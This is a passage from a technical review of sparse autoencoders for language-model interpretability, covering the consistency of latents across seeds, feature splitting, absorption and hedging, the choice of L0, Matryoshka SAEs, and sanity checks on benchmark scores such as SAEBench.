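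| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs were by far the most repeatable but explained about 6 points less variance than TopK. On Pythia-160M, however, Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent and ReLU did worse. Their score averages similarity over the whole dictionary, so the many ReLU latents that rarely fired and matched poorly lowered it. The model may matter too, since Paulo and Belrose, who also found ReLU more repeatable, used GPT-2.

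### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights to the usual loss L:

L + λ_w(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

‖E‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights. The idea is that sparsity alone allows many solutions, and a preference for small weights rules some of them out.

If the decoder vectors have unit norm, the decoder's half of this penalty is constant. The squared entries of each vector add up to 1, so ‖D‖² equals M, the number of decoder vectors, whatever their directions. The penalty then acts only on the encoder. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights would still affect the decoder, because the absolute values sum to 1 for the unit vector (1, 0) and 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8).

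On Pythia-70M, the encoder penalty still raised the share of live latents with a counterpart in another seed, judged on both encoder and decoder vectors, from under 2% to about 35%. But the baseline was unusually unstable. Without the penalty, decoder vectors had an average similarity of at most 0.32 to their closest match in another run, whereas Lim and colleagues got 0.79 at the same layer of the same model with half as many latents. It is not clear why the baselines differ so much, but the improvement might be much smaller over a more stable one.

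The penalty leaves only about a tenth of the latents alive, and a smaller ordinary SAE might do just as well. Jedryszek and Crook also report that steering with the surviving latents succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. But they steered only with latents that had received a valid description, which included all 300 sampled latents in the ordinary SAE but only 185 of 300 in the penalised one. If steering with the other 115 had always failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%.

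### Anchoring latents to data points

An ordinary decoder vector can point anywhere, including directions that no activation comes close to. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over all the data would take too much computation, so they average the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations instead. A relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a small distance away from its average.

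On DINOv2, an image model, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Stability here is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching across four runs. The two explained almost the same share of variance, 89.3% and 89.5%. In a separate test on collages of known objects, single latents of the relaxed SAEs identified the objects with about 94% to 96% accuracy, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK. This suggests that anchoring makes the latents better as well as more repeatable.

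However, the published code starts each decoder vector exactly at a cluster centre. If the four runs used the same centres, they also started with the same decoder, which could raise their agreement just as a shared seed could in Gemma Scope. The anchored dictionary was also much less varied than the TopK one, with a stable rank (another estimate of how many directions a set of vectors uses) of 5.9 compared with 141.6. Fel and colleagues see this as useful structure, but some latents were nearly identical.

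The method may not carry over to text. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on language model activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Pooling several runs

A team can also combine several runs instead of making one run more repeatable. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) average the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries and dividing the activations by the number of SAEs. The joined dictionary contains near-copies of every latent that recurs, and each token activates latents from every SAE, so eight SAEs with k = 64 have up to 512 active latents per token. To reduce the duplication, they also tried boosting, which trains each new SAE on the error left by the earlier ones. They report that both methods can improve reconstruction and stability over a single SAE with the same total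 number of latents and similar sparsity.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability, so the dictionary stayed at its original size. After brief training on about 2 million more tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. Its automated interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while two scores for removing or altering targeted information fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

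The method needed only a modest number of source SAEs, but a team still has to train them all. The extra training also made some of the selected latents less likely to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less repeatable directions help with reconstruction, which fits their view that unstable latents are more than noise.

### Putting latents in a fixed order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, build on Matryoshka SAEs, which train a few nested parts of the dictionary, as well as the whole, to reconstruct the activations on their own. Their ordered SAE does this for every possible cut-off, so latent 1 must be useful alone, latents 1 and 2 together, and so on. Latents that account for more of the data therefore come earlier in the list. Wang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the best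 solution recovers the true features in order of frequency.

On synthetic data with 100 true features, the ordered SAE's latents had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The benefit was smaller on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. Different seeds put latents in much the same order, but average similarity across the whole dictionary was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs. The ordered SAE was ahead only for the early latents and fell behind between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of its 4,096 latents. It also took more compute to train and reconstructed activations slightly less accurately.

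One of their results is a reason to be cautious about consistency scores in general. When they trained two ordered SAEs from the same seed on different text, the order of the latents agreed almost perfectly, but they suspect this was because the late latents had barely moved from their starting weights.

### Should papers report consistency?

Song and colleagues argue that papers should routinely report how consistent an SAE's latents are across seeds. They measure this by matching the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. They reason that others can't replicate a finding about a latent that appears in only one run, and that researchers could reuse labels across SAEs if latents recurred. They add that when an SAE is trained on private data, recurrence across runs is one of the few signs that its latents are not accidents.

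Song and colleagues dispute the claim that consistency is out of reach, reporting a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, averaged over pairs of runs. This is close to a best case, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest score. Similarity also varied widely between latents, averaging 0.51 for the 127 that fired least often and 0.96 for the 33 that fired most often, so they recommend breaking the score down by firing frequency. Matched latents with higher similarity also tended to have closer meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

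Another objection is that exploratory work doesn't need stable latents, and that too much focus on stability could hold it back. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is fine for exploring, but want a consistency check before anyone bases a claim about causes or safety on a latent. They also reply to those who care more about circuits (the larger mechanisms that features form together) that a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change from run to run. This is persuasive for circuits built from unstable latents, but a circuit described in terms of whole subspaces might still recur across seeds. They list this broader kind of consistency as future work.

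A low similarity score between runs does not always mean that an SAE has missed the true features. In one synthetic test, SAEs with 160 latents were trained on data with 80 true features. Their latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other across runs with only 0.77. With spare latents, an SAE can represent the same feature in several acceptable ways, which differ between runs. When the SAEs instead had 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because no SAE had enough latents to represent them all.

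## How do dictionary size and the sparsity level change the list of features?

Anyone training an SAE on a language model has to choose a dictionary size without knowing how many features the model has, and an L0 without knowing how many features are active on a typical token. These choices affect how broad or narrow the latents are, and whether a latent fires on all the tokens that fit its label.

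### One broad latent becomes several narrow ones

Training a larger dictionary on the same activations often replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting with the task of identifying a word's first letter, where answers are easy to check. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for words starting with L, one that fired on the lowercase letter and one that fired on the capital.

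A feature counts as split if a classifier trained on the best two latents has an F1 more than 0.03 higher than one trained on the best single latent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. By this test, L was split and N was not. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

Because of splitting, the number of latents for a concept depends on the SAE's size and sparsity. This isn't necessarily a problem, since both L latents are easy to find and a researcher may prefer to have them separate.

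### Why a latent for L words can miss "lion"

In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general latent on some inputs. This is more harmful because the general latent still seems to track the whole feature.

Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents words that start with L and (0, 1) represents the word "lion". Every "lion" token also starts with L, so its activation vector is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction would activate both latents on "lion".

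Alternatively, the "lion" latent could write the whole vector (1, 1) while the "starts with L" latent stays off. The reconstruction would still be perfect, and the L1 penalty would be lower because the total activation would fall from 2 to 1.41, as with the merged latent described earlier. The "starts with L" latent only needs an encoder vector of (1, −1), which gives a match of 1 on other L words and 0 on "lion".

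Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss favours absorption at every step between the two solutions. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent has encoder vector (1, −δ) and decoder vector (1, 0), and the specific latent has encoder vector (0, 1) and decoder vector (δ, 1). On "lion", the general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The total activation is

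(1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ

which falls steadily as δ grows. This count ignores the growing length of the specific latent's decoder vector. If the penalty includes that length, the total becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it can activate only k latents on each token. Absorption frees one of those k places for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error. This incentive exists only if the dictionary has room for a "lion" latent, which helps explain why absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow.

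Chanin and colleagues found a clear case at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words starting with S (F1 of 0.81) but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

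They then removed the "short" latent while the model was spelling the word, and the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that nobody would have labelled as a spelling latent.

Absorption can also be partial. In a synthetic test where the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 1.00 when the feature appeared alone. When the specific feature was also present, the latent fired at 0.22, or not at all if the general feature was a little weaker than usual. A weaker version of the pattern appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

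Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it only counts cases where the general latents are completely silent and one other latent clearly dominates. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token.

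More training data may also increase absorption. Ghosh and colleagues score SAEs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no absorption. In one group of SAEs with an L0 of about 2,000, the score fell from 0.892 with 5 million training activations to 0.659 with 500 million.

### Which latents in a larger SAE are new?

A larger dictionary could contain features that a smaller one missed, or divide the same features more finely. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish these two cases. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

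If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the stitched SAE now adds it to the reconstruction twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents below the similarity threshold described earlier counted as new, and the rest counted as refinements.

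An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 (43%) that were new compared with an SAE with 768. Adding all the new latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One new latent fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Latents can also differ because of the random seed, but when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close counterpart, so most of the 43% seems to come from the change in size. This reasoning might not hold for TopK SAEs, which vary more between seeds.

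The refinements had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE, because adding them would duplicate information. Leask and colleagues grouped latents from the two SAEs that had similar decoder vectors, then replaced all of the smaller SAE's latents in each group with the larger SAE's at once. These swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented much the same information with fewer active latents. The researchers could gradually turn a small SAE into a larger one by adding the new latents and then swapping in the refinements.

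Some refinements were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined those latents. For example, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two latents. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This is sparser, but the larger SAE then has no separate latent for blue.

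### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues tested for combined latents with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors instead of a model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of these to represent each of the 49,152 decoder vectors from a GPT-2 SAE. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

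To check whether such breakdowns make sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with their closest matches from that SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse.

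The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so its breakdowns are incomplete. GPT-2 could still have a separate Einstein feature, because absorption would produce the same pattern. The decoder vector of an absorbing latent includes the more general directions, so an Einstein latent could combine a real Einstein feature with directions for "scientist" and "German" that other latents would otherwise contribute.

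### What a present or missing latent tells us

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. Their small SAEs were incomplete and the latents in their large SAEs were often divisible, so they concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to give a canonical set. Their study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. Larger dictionaries are also less consistent across seeds, which is another reason to doubt that they approach one correct list.

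If an SAE has no latent for punctuation, the model may still represent punctuation as a single feature. The dictionary may be too small to include that feature, or the SAE may have split it into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Searching one dictionary is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks a feature. A probe trained directly on the activations is a useful check. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched such a probe at identifying the first letters of tokens.

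A claim that a feature is present can also be misleading. The "starts with S" latent looks perfect if a researcher checks only the examples that activate it most strongly, because those examples don't include the S words it misses. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters most when a latent is supposed to catch every instance of a behaviour such as bias or deception. The label "words starting with S, with exceptions" would be more accurate, but we would need to find the exceptions first.

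### Small dictionaries merge correlated features

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption. However, *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to track every feature, its latents pick up parts of the features it leaves out.

To see why, take two features f₁ and f₂ with perpendicular directions of length one, both with strength 1 when present. The SAE has a single latent, which fires exactly when f₁ is present, and an offset c. To minimise the squared error, c should equal the average activation when f₁ is absent, and the decoder vector should equal the difference between the averages with and without f₁:

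decoder vector = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)] f₂

P(f₂ | f₁) is the probability that f₂ is present when f₁ is. If the two features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent includes none of f₂. If f₂ is present 20% of the time with f₁ and never without it, the latent includes 0.2 times f₂. If f₂ is present 10% of the time with f₁ and 20% without it, the latent includes −0.1 times f₂.

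Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs in these settings and found the same signs. In the first case with a correlation, the latent was about a quarter as similar to f₂ as to f₁. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent the mixing in either case. The stronger penalty did prevent it when f₂ also occurred without f₁ but was more common with it, because mixing in some f₂ then made the latent fire on extra tokens.

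Hedging, in which latents include parts of features the SAE doesn't track separately, can be measured by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, training it further, and comparing it with a copy that received the same extra training but no new latents. If the old latents were hedging, parts of the newly tracked features should move from them into the new latents. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this happened much more in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some hedging remained even with 65,536. In one example, a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages took the largest component from an existing latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which mostly appears in links to stylesheets.

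Hedging and absorption therefore make opposite demands on dictionary size.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |
| Does each feature have a latent? | Yes | No, at least one lacks its own |
| Effect on the latent | Misses some cases it should fire on | Contains part of another feature |
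| Gets worse with | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

### Too low an L0 also mixes features

An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still mix features together if too few latents can fire at once. Suppose features A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE can use only one latent per token. A appears on half of the tokens that contain B but is much rarer elsewhere, so the two are positively correlated.

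With correct latents, the SAE reconstructs B perfectly when B is alone. When both are present, it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1, so the average error on tokens with B is 0.5. If the B latent tilts to (0.6, 0.8), the error when B is alone rises to 0.36, but the error when both are present falls to 0.04, so the average is 0.2. Tokens with A alone still use the A latent, so their error doesn't change. The mixed latent gives the better reconstruction, so training will push the SAE toward it.

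In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use synthetic data to show that an SAE can learn incorrect features when its L0 is too low. In one test, five features were each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned them correctly. Another SAE, started at the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each included some of it. When the correlations were negative, they each included a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

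In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore favor the SAE with the wrong features.

Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, but many latents were still correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this mixing may partly explain why steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results, since changing one latent would push the model in several unrelated directions at once, but they did not test this.

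Their account gives L0 a larger role than the earlier hedging study did. In that study, very low L0 increased hedging only slightly compared with the effect of dictionary size. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier measure only records what changes when new latents are added, so it could miss the mixing that low L0 can cause among features that already have latents.

### How to choose L0

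We can't count the active features in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder vectors should be more similar. Their measure, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors. On synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0.

In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks peaked near the same point. Many published SAEs for large models have an L0 under 100, so the paper concludes that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

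c_dec is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents appeared to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because their thresholds differ between latents.

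The best L0 also depends on the test. In the absorption study, Gemma Scope's latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in later layers. At lower L0, they rarely fired wrongly but missed many cases. At higher L0, they missed few cases but often fired wrongly. Chanin and colleagues caution against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, which varied by letter. A single spelling task is weaker evidence about a whole dictionary than 100 varied tasks, but it might be a better guide for someone studying spelling.

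A practical way to choose L0 is to train SAEs at several values, find where c_dec starts to rise steeply as L0 falls, and compare a few values above that point on tasks that matter for the project. If L0 changes during training, it should start high and come down. In a synthetic test where the correct L0 was 11, an SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents after reaching 11.

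With an L1 penalty, a team can't set L0 directly, and λ doesn't determine it, even when the activations are scaled consistently. In Anthropic's example from earlier, training longer with fewer latents cut L0 by 30% while the error and L1 term barely changed. This can happen because a latent that fires at 0.01 hardly affects the L1 term but counts as much towards L0 as one that fires at 10. Anthropic does not say whether the latents changed too, but two SAEs with nearly equal losses can clearly differ in L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider critical. Teams should therefore report the L0 they measured as well as the λ they chose.

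### Matryoshka SAEs keep general latents

If large dictionaries lose general features and small ones lose specific features, we might want both in one SAE. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by nesting dictionaries inside one another. If the nested sizes are m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖²

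plus the usual term for reviving dead latents. Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first m₁ latents only, x̂₂ uses the first m₂, and so on.

This changes the incentive in the "lion" example. Suppose the "starts with L" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "lion" latent is only in the largest. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "lion" tokens without the "lion" latent, so the first term of the loss would rise if the "starts with L" latent didn't activate on them.

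In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words in an SAE with 300 latents. The matching latent in an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents no longer fired on the name "Lily", which had its own latent. On synthetic data with general and specific features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered both kinds, while an ordinary SAE of the same size showed absorption.

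At an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs, and their decoder vectors overlapped less. They also did better at probing and at removing a chosen concept. As dictionary size grew, these results often held steady or improved, while those of other designs got worse. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took somewhat longer to train.

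A less obvious problem is hedging. The inner dictionaries are small SAEs, so they mix in parts of features they have no room for. Hedging adds specific features to a general latent's encoder vector, whereas absorption subtracts them. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues balanced the two effects by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In one synthetic case, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary almost cancelled both effects.

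One experiment on Gemma 2 2B used a Matryoshka SAE with five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768. Each size had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest counted about a third as much as the full dictionary. Over ten seeds, this did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on probing, feature splitting and one test of removing a targeted concept. Higher weights did better on a similar test of removing a misleading cue, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance the two problems for every feature.

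*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same latents appear in different runs or at different sparsity levels.

### Are larger dictionaries better?

In 2024, the evidence seemed to favour larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents generally did better on four measures: how little their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions, how well the best single latent classified text in 61 tasks, how well simple patterns of tokens explained when latents fired, and how few of the model's outputs changed when the researchers removed one latent.

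Raising L0 made latents harder to explain with token patterns but improved the classification and removal measures. These trends no longer held when L0 approached the length of the activation vector, and classification on GPT-2 was best at an intermediate L0.

These measures did not test for absorption directly. The classification test also picks the best latent for each task, so some improvement is unsurprising when a larger dictionary provides more candidates. Leask and colleagues later ran a similar test on eight datasets with GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. Accuracy rose with size on some datasets but not on others, and the SAEs' scores for removing a chosen concept without affecting others tended to fall as the dictionary grew.

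Researchers now usually score SAEs on a wider set of tests, such as those in SAEBench. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, report reconstruction and L0 along with absorption, automated interpretability, probing and several measures of how cleanly an SAE separates or removes concepts. A larger dictionary can do better on one of these tests and worse on another, so the best size depends on the SAE's intended use.

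## Can the standard quality scores tell a good dictionary from a bad one?

A quality score helps a team choose between SAEs only if better dictionaries score higher by more than the noise. Because we don't know a language model's true features, researchers have tested the scores on SAEs that should score badly, such as partly random ones, and on SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features. They have found problems with most of the standard scores.

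### Better loss curves, worse latents

In February 2024, Anthropic described a case where the usual comparison of reconstructions at equal sparsity pointed the wrong way. To reduce shrinkage, the team replaced the L1 penalty on each latent activation f with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

where A and B are constants. Near zero, this penalty has the same slope as an L1 penalty with coefficient A, and it levels off for strong activations, like the 2025 penalty described earlier. The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret.

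The team traced the problem to latents that fired too often, some of them on more than 10% of tokens. L0 can't show this because it only counts active latents. Ten latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add 1 to L0, and so do 1,000 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens.

Changing both constants and the SAE design did not help, and Anthropic had no good explanation. One idea was that the L1 penalty keeps latents rare by pushing down strong activations. The simplest version of this idea implies that a large enough tanh penalty should also remove the frequent latents, but even large penalties did not. Anthropic set the method aside but returned to a tanh penalty in 2025.

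### Two loss figures for the same SAEs

The loss can also depend on how a team measures it. In 2024, two groups got different figures for how much the open SAEs for GPT-2 small (the ones with the ghost-gradient bug) damaged the model's predictions. These SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, according to their model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*.

The first group had tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, the length used in training, while the second had used passages of any length. When the second group also limited its passages to 128 tokens, it reproduced the first group's figures. The SAEs did much more damage on longer passages.

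The second group's own SAEs, trained on Pythia-70m, did not have this problem. One possible reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so later positions may produce activations unlike any the SAE saw in training. Another is that the second group trained on passages of varying length. The first group's figure was right for short passages but too optimistic for general use, so it may be best to report a figure for each.

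The groups' squared errors differed too, mostly because one group divided the error by the variance of the activations. Both also averaged over the entries of each vector instead of summing them, which made the error 768 times smaller on GPT-2 and 512 times smaller on Pythia-70m. Explained variance avoids these problems because any constant factor cancels out.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to give a broader picture than reconstruction and sparsity alone. Besides loss recovered and feature absorption, its main scores are:

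- **Sparse probing.** The researcher finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on those latents alone. The score is its accuracy.
- **Automated interpretability.** A language model describes a latent from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate it. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.
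- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** A classifier has learned an unwanted cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. The researcher switches off the N latents most associated with gender. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the cue that this restores.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** The researcher trains one classifier for each of several classes and switches off the N latents that matter most to one of them. The score is how much more that classifier's accuracy falls than the others'.
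- **RAVEL.** The researcher copies latent values from one entity to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs and found that those with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other scores. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs described in the previous section held on several scores when L0 was between 40 and 200 but often disappeared above 200. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did best on single-latent probing. The ranking of designs therefore depends on both the score and the sparsity.

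### Partly random SAEs score almost as well

If a score measures how well an SAE has learned a model's features, an SAE that can't learn them properly should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder** keeps every decoder vector at its random starting direction, while the encoder learns as usual.
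- **Soft-Frozen Decoder** lets the decoder vectors move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen Encoder** keeps the encoder vectors random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares baselines with ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the best baseline for each score came close to the ordinary SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for single-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, measured with RAVEL. The paper's abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site gives the same figures.

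The baselines are the Frozen Decoder for the probing score and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for the editing score. The table shows all the baselines for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
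| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons, covering two SAE designs and three layers in the two models. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With only three seeds, the tests could have missed small real differences in the remaining comparisons. The scores can therefore often distinguish a fully trained SAE from a baseline, but the gap is surprisingly small.

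Of the scores on which the Soft-Frozen Decoder trailed BatchTopK, automated interpretability had the smallest gap, at 0.88 against 0.90. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Still, some latents in the partly random SAEs had sensible descriptions, such as one for expressions about future events and deadlines.

These baselines might do so well partly because half of each SAE still learns from the activations of a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines may also do well on probing because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

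The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less restricted than its name suggests. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting vector still allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A random starting vector is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises their similarity to about 0.6. That is high in a space with 2,304 dimensions, and not far below the 0.7 threshold that many researchers use to count two latents as the same.

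Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting vector. This rules out close alignment but not a similarity of 0.6. Their stricter versions are better evidence. When decoder vectors had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with their starting directions, which caps their similarity to a given feature at about 0.3, the SAE still scored 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on causal editing.

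The 0.8 limit was chosen after measurements showed how little decoder vectors moved in ordinary training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder vectors were still close to where they started. This lack of movement could help explain why dictionaries depend on the seed, but the measurements cover only the first tenth of training.

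### What happens when the whole SAE is random?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of the SAEBench scores and includes a harsher control. This control is an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights and a single threshold, adjusted until its L0 matches that of a published Gemma Scope SAE. A second control keeps the published SAE's encoder but shuffles its decoder vectors among the latents. The table compares both controls with the published SAE and includes a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

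| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, five latents, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The fully random SAE did clearly worse on every score, so the scores are sensitive to learning. This also makes the results of Korznikov and colleagues easier to interpret, since their baselines keep one half of the SAE random but train the other half. However, the fully random SAE still reached about 74% on both probing scores, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that it had learned something.

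Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or automated interpretability scores, because both methods use only the latents' activations. These scores therefore provide no evidence about whether the decoder vectors are right, which matters for steering, where a researcher adds a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations. SCR, TPP and RAVEL do use the decoder, and their scores collapsed.

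### High explained variance without the true features

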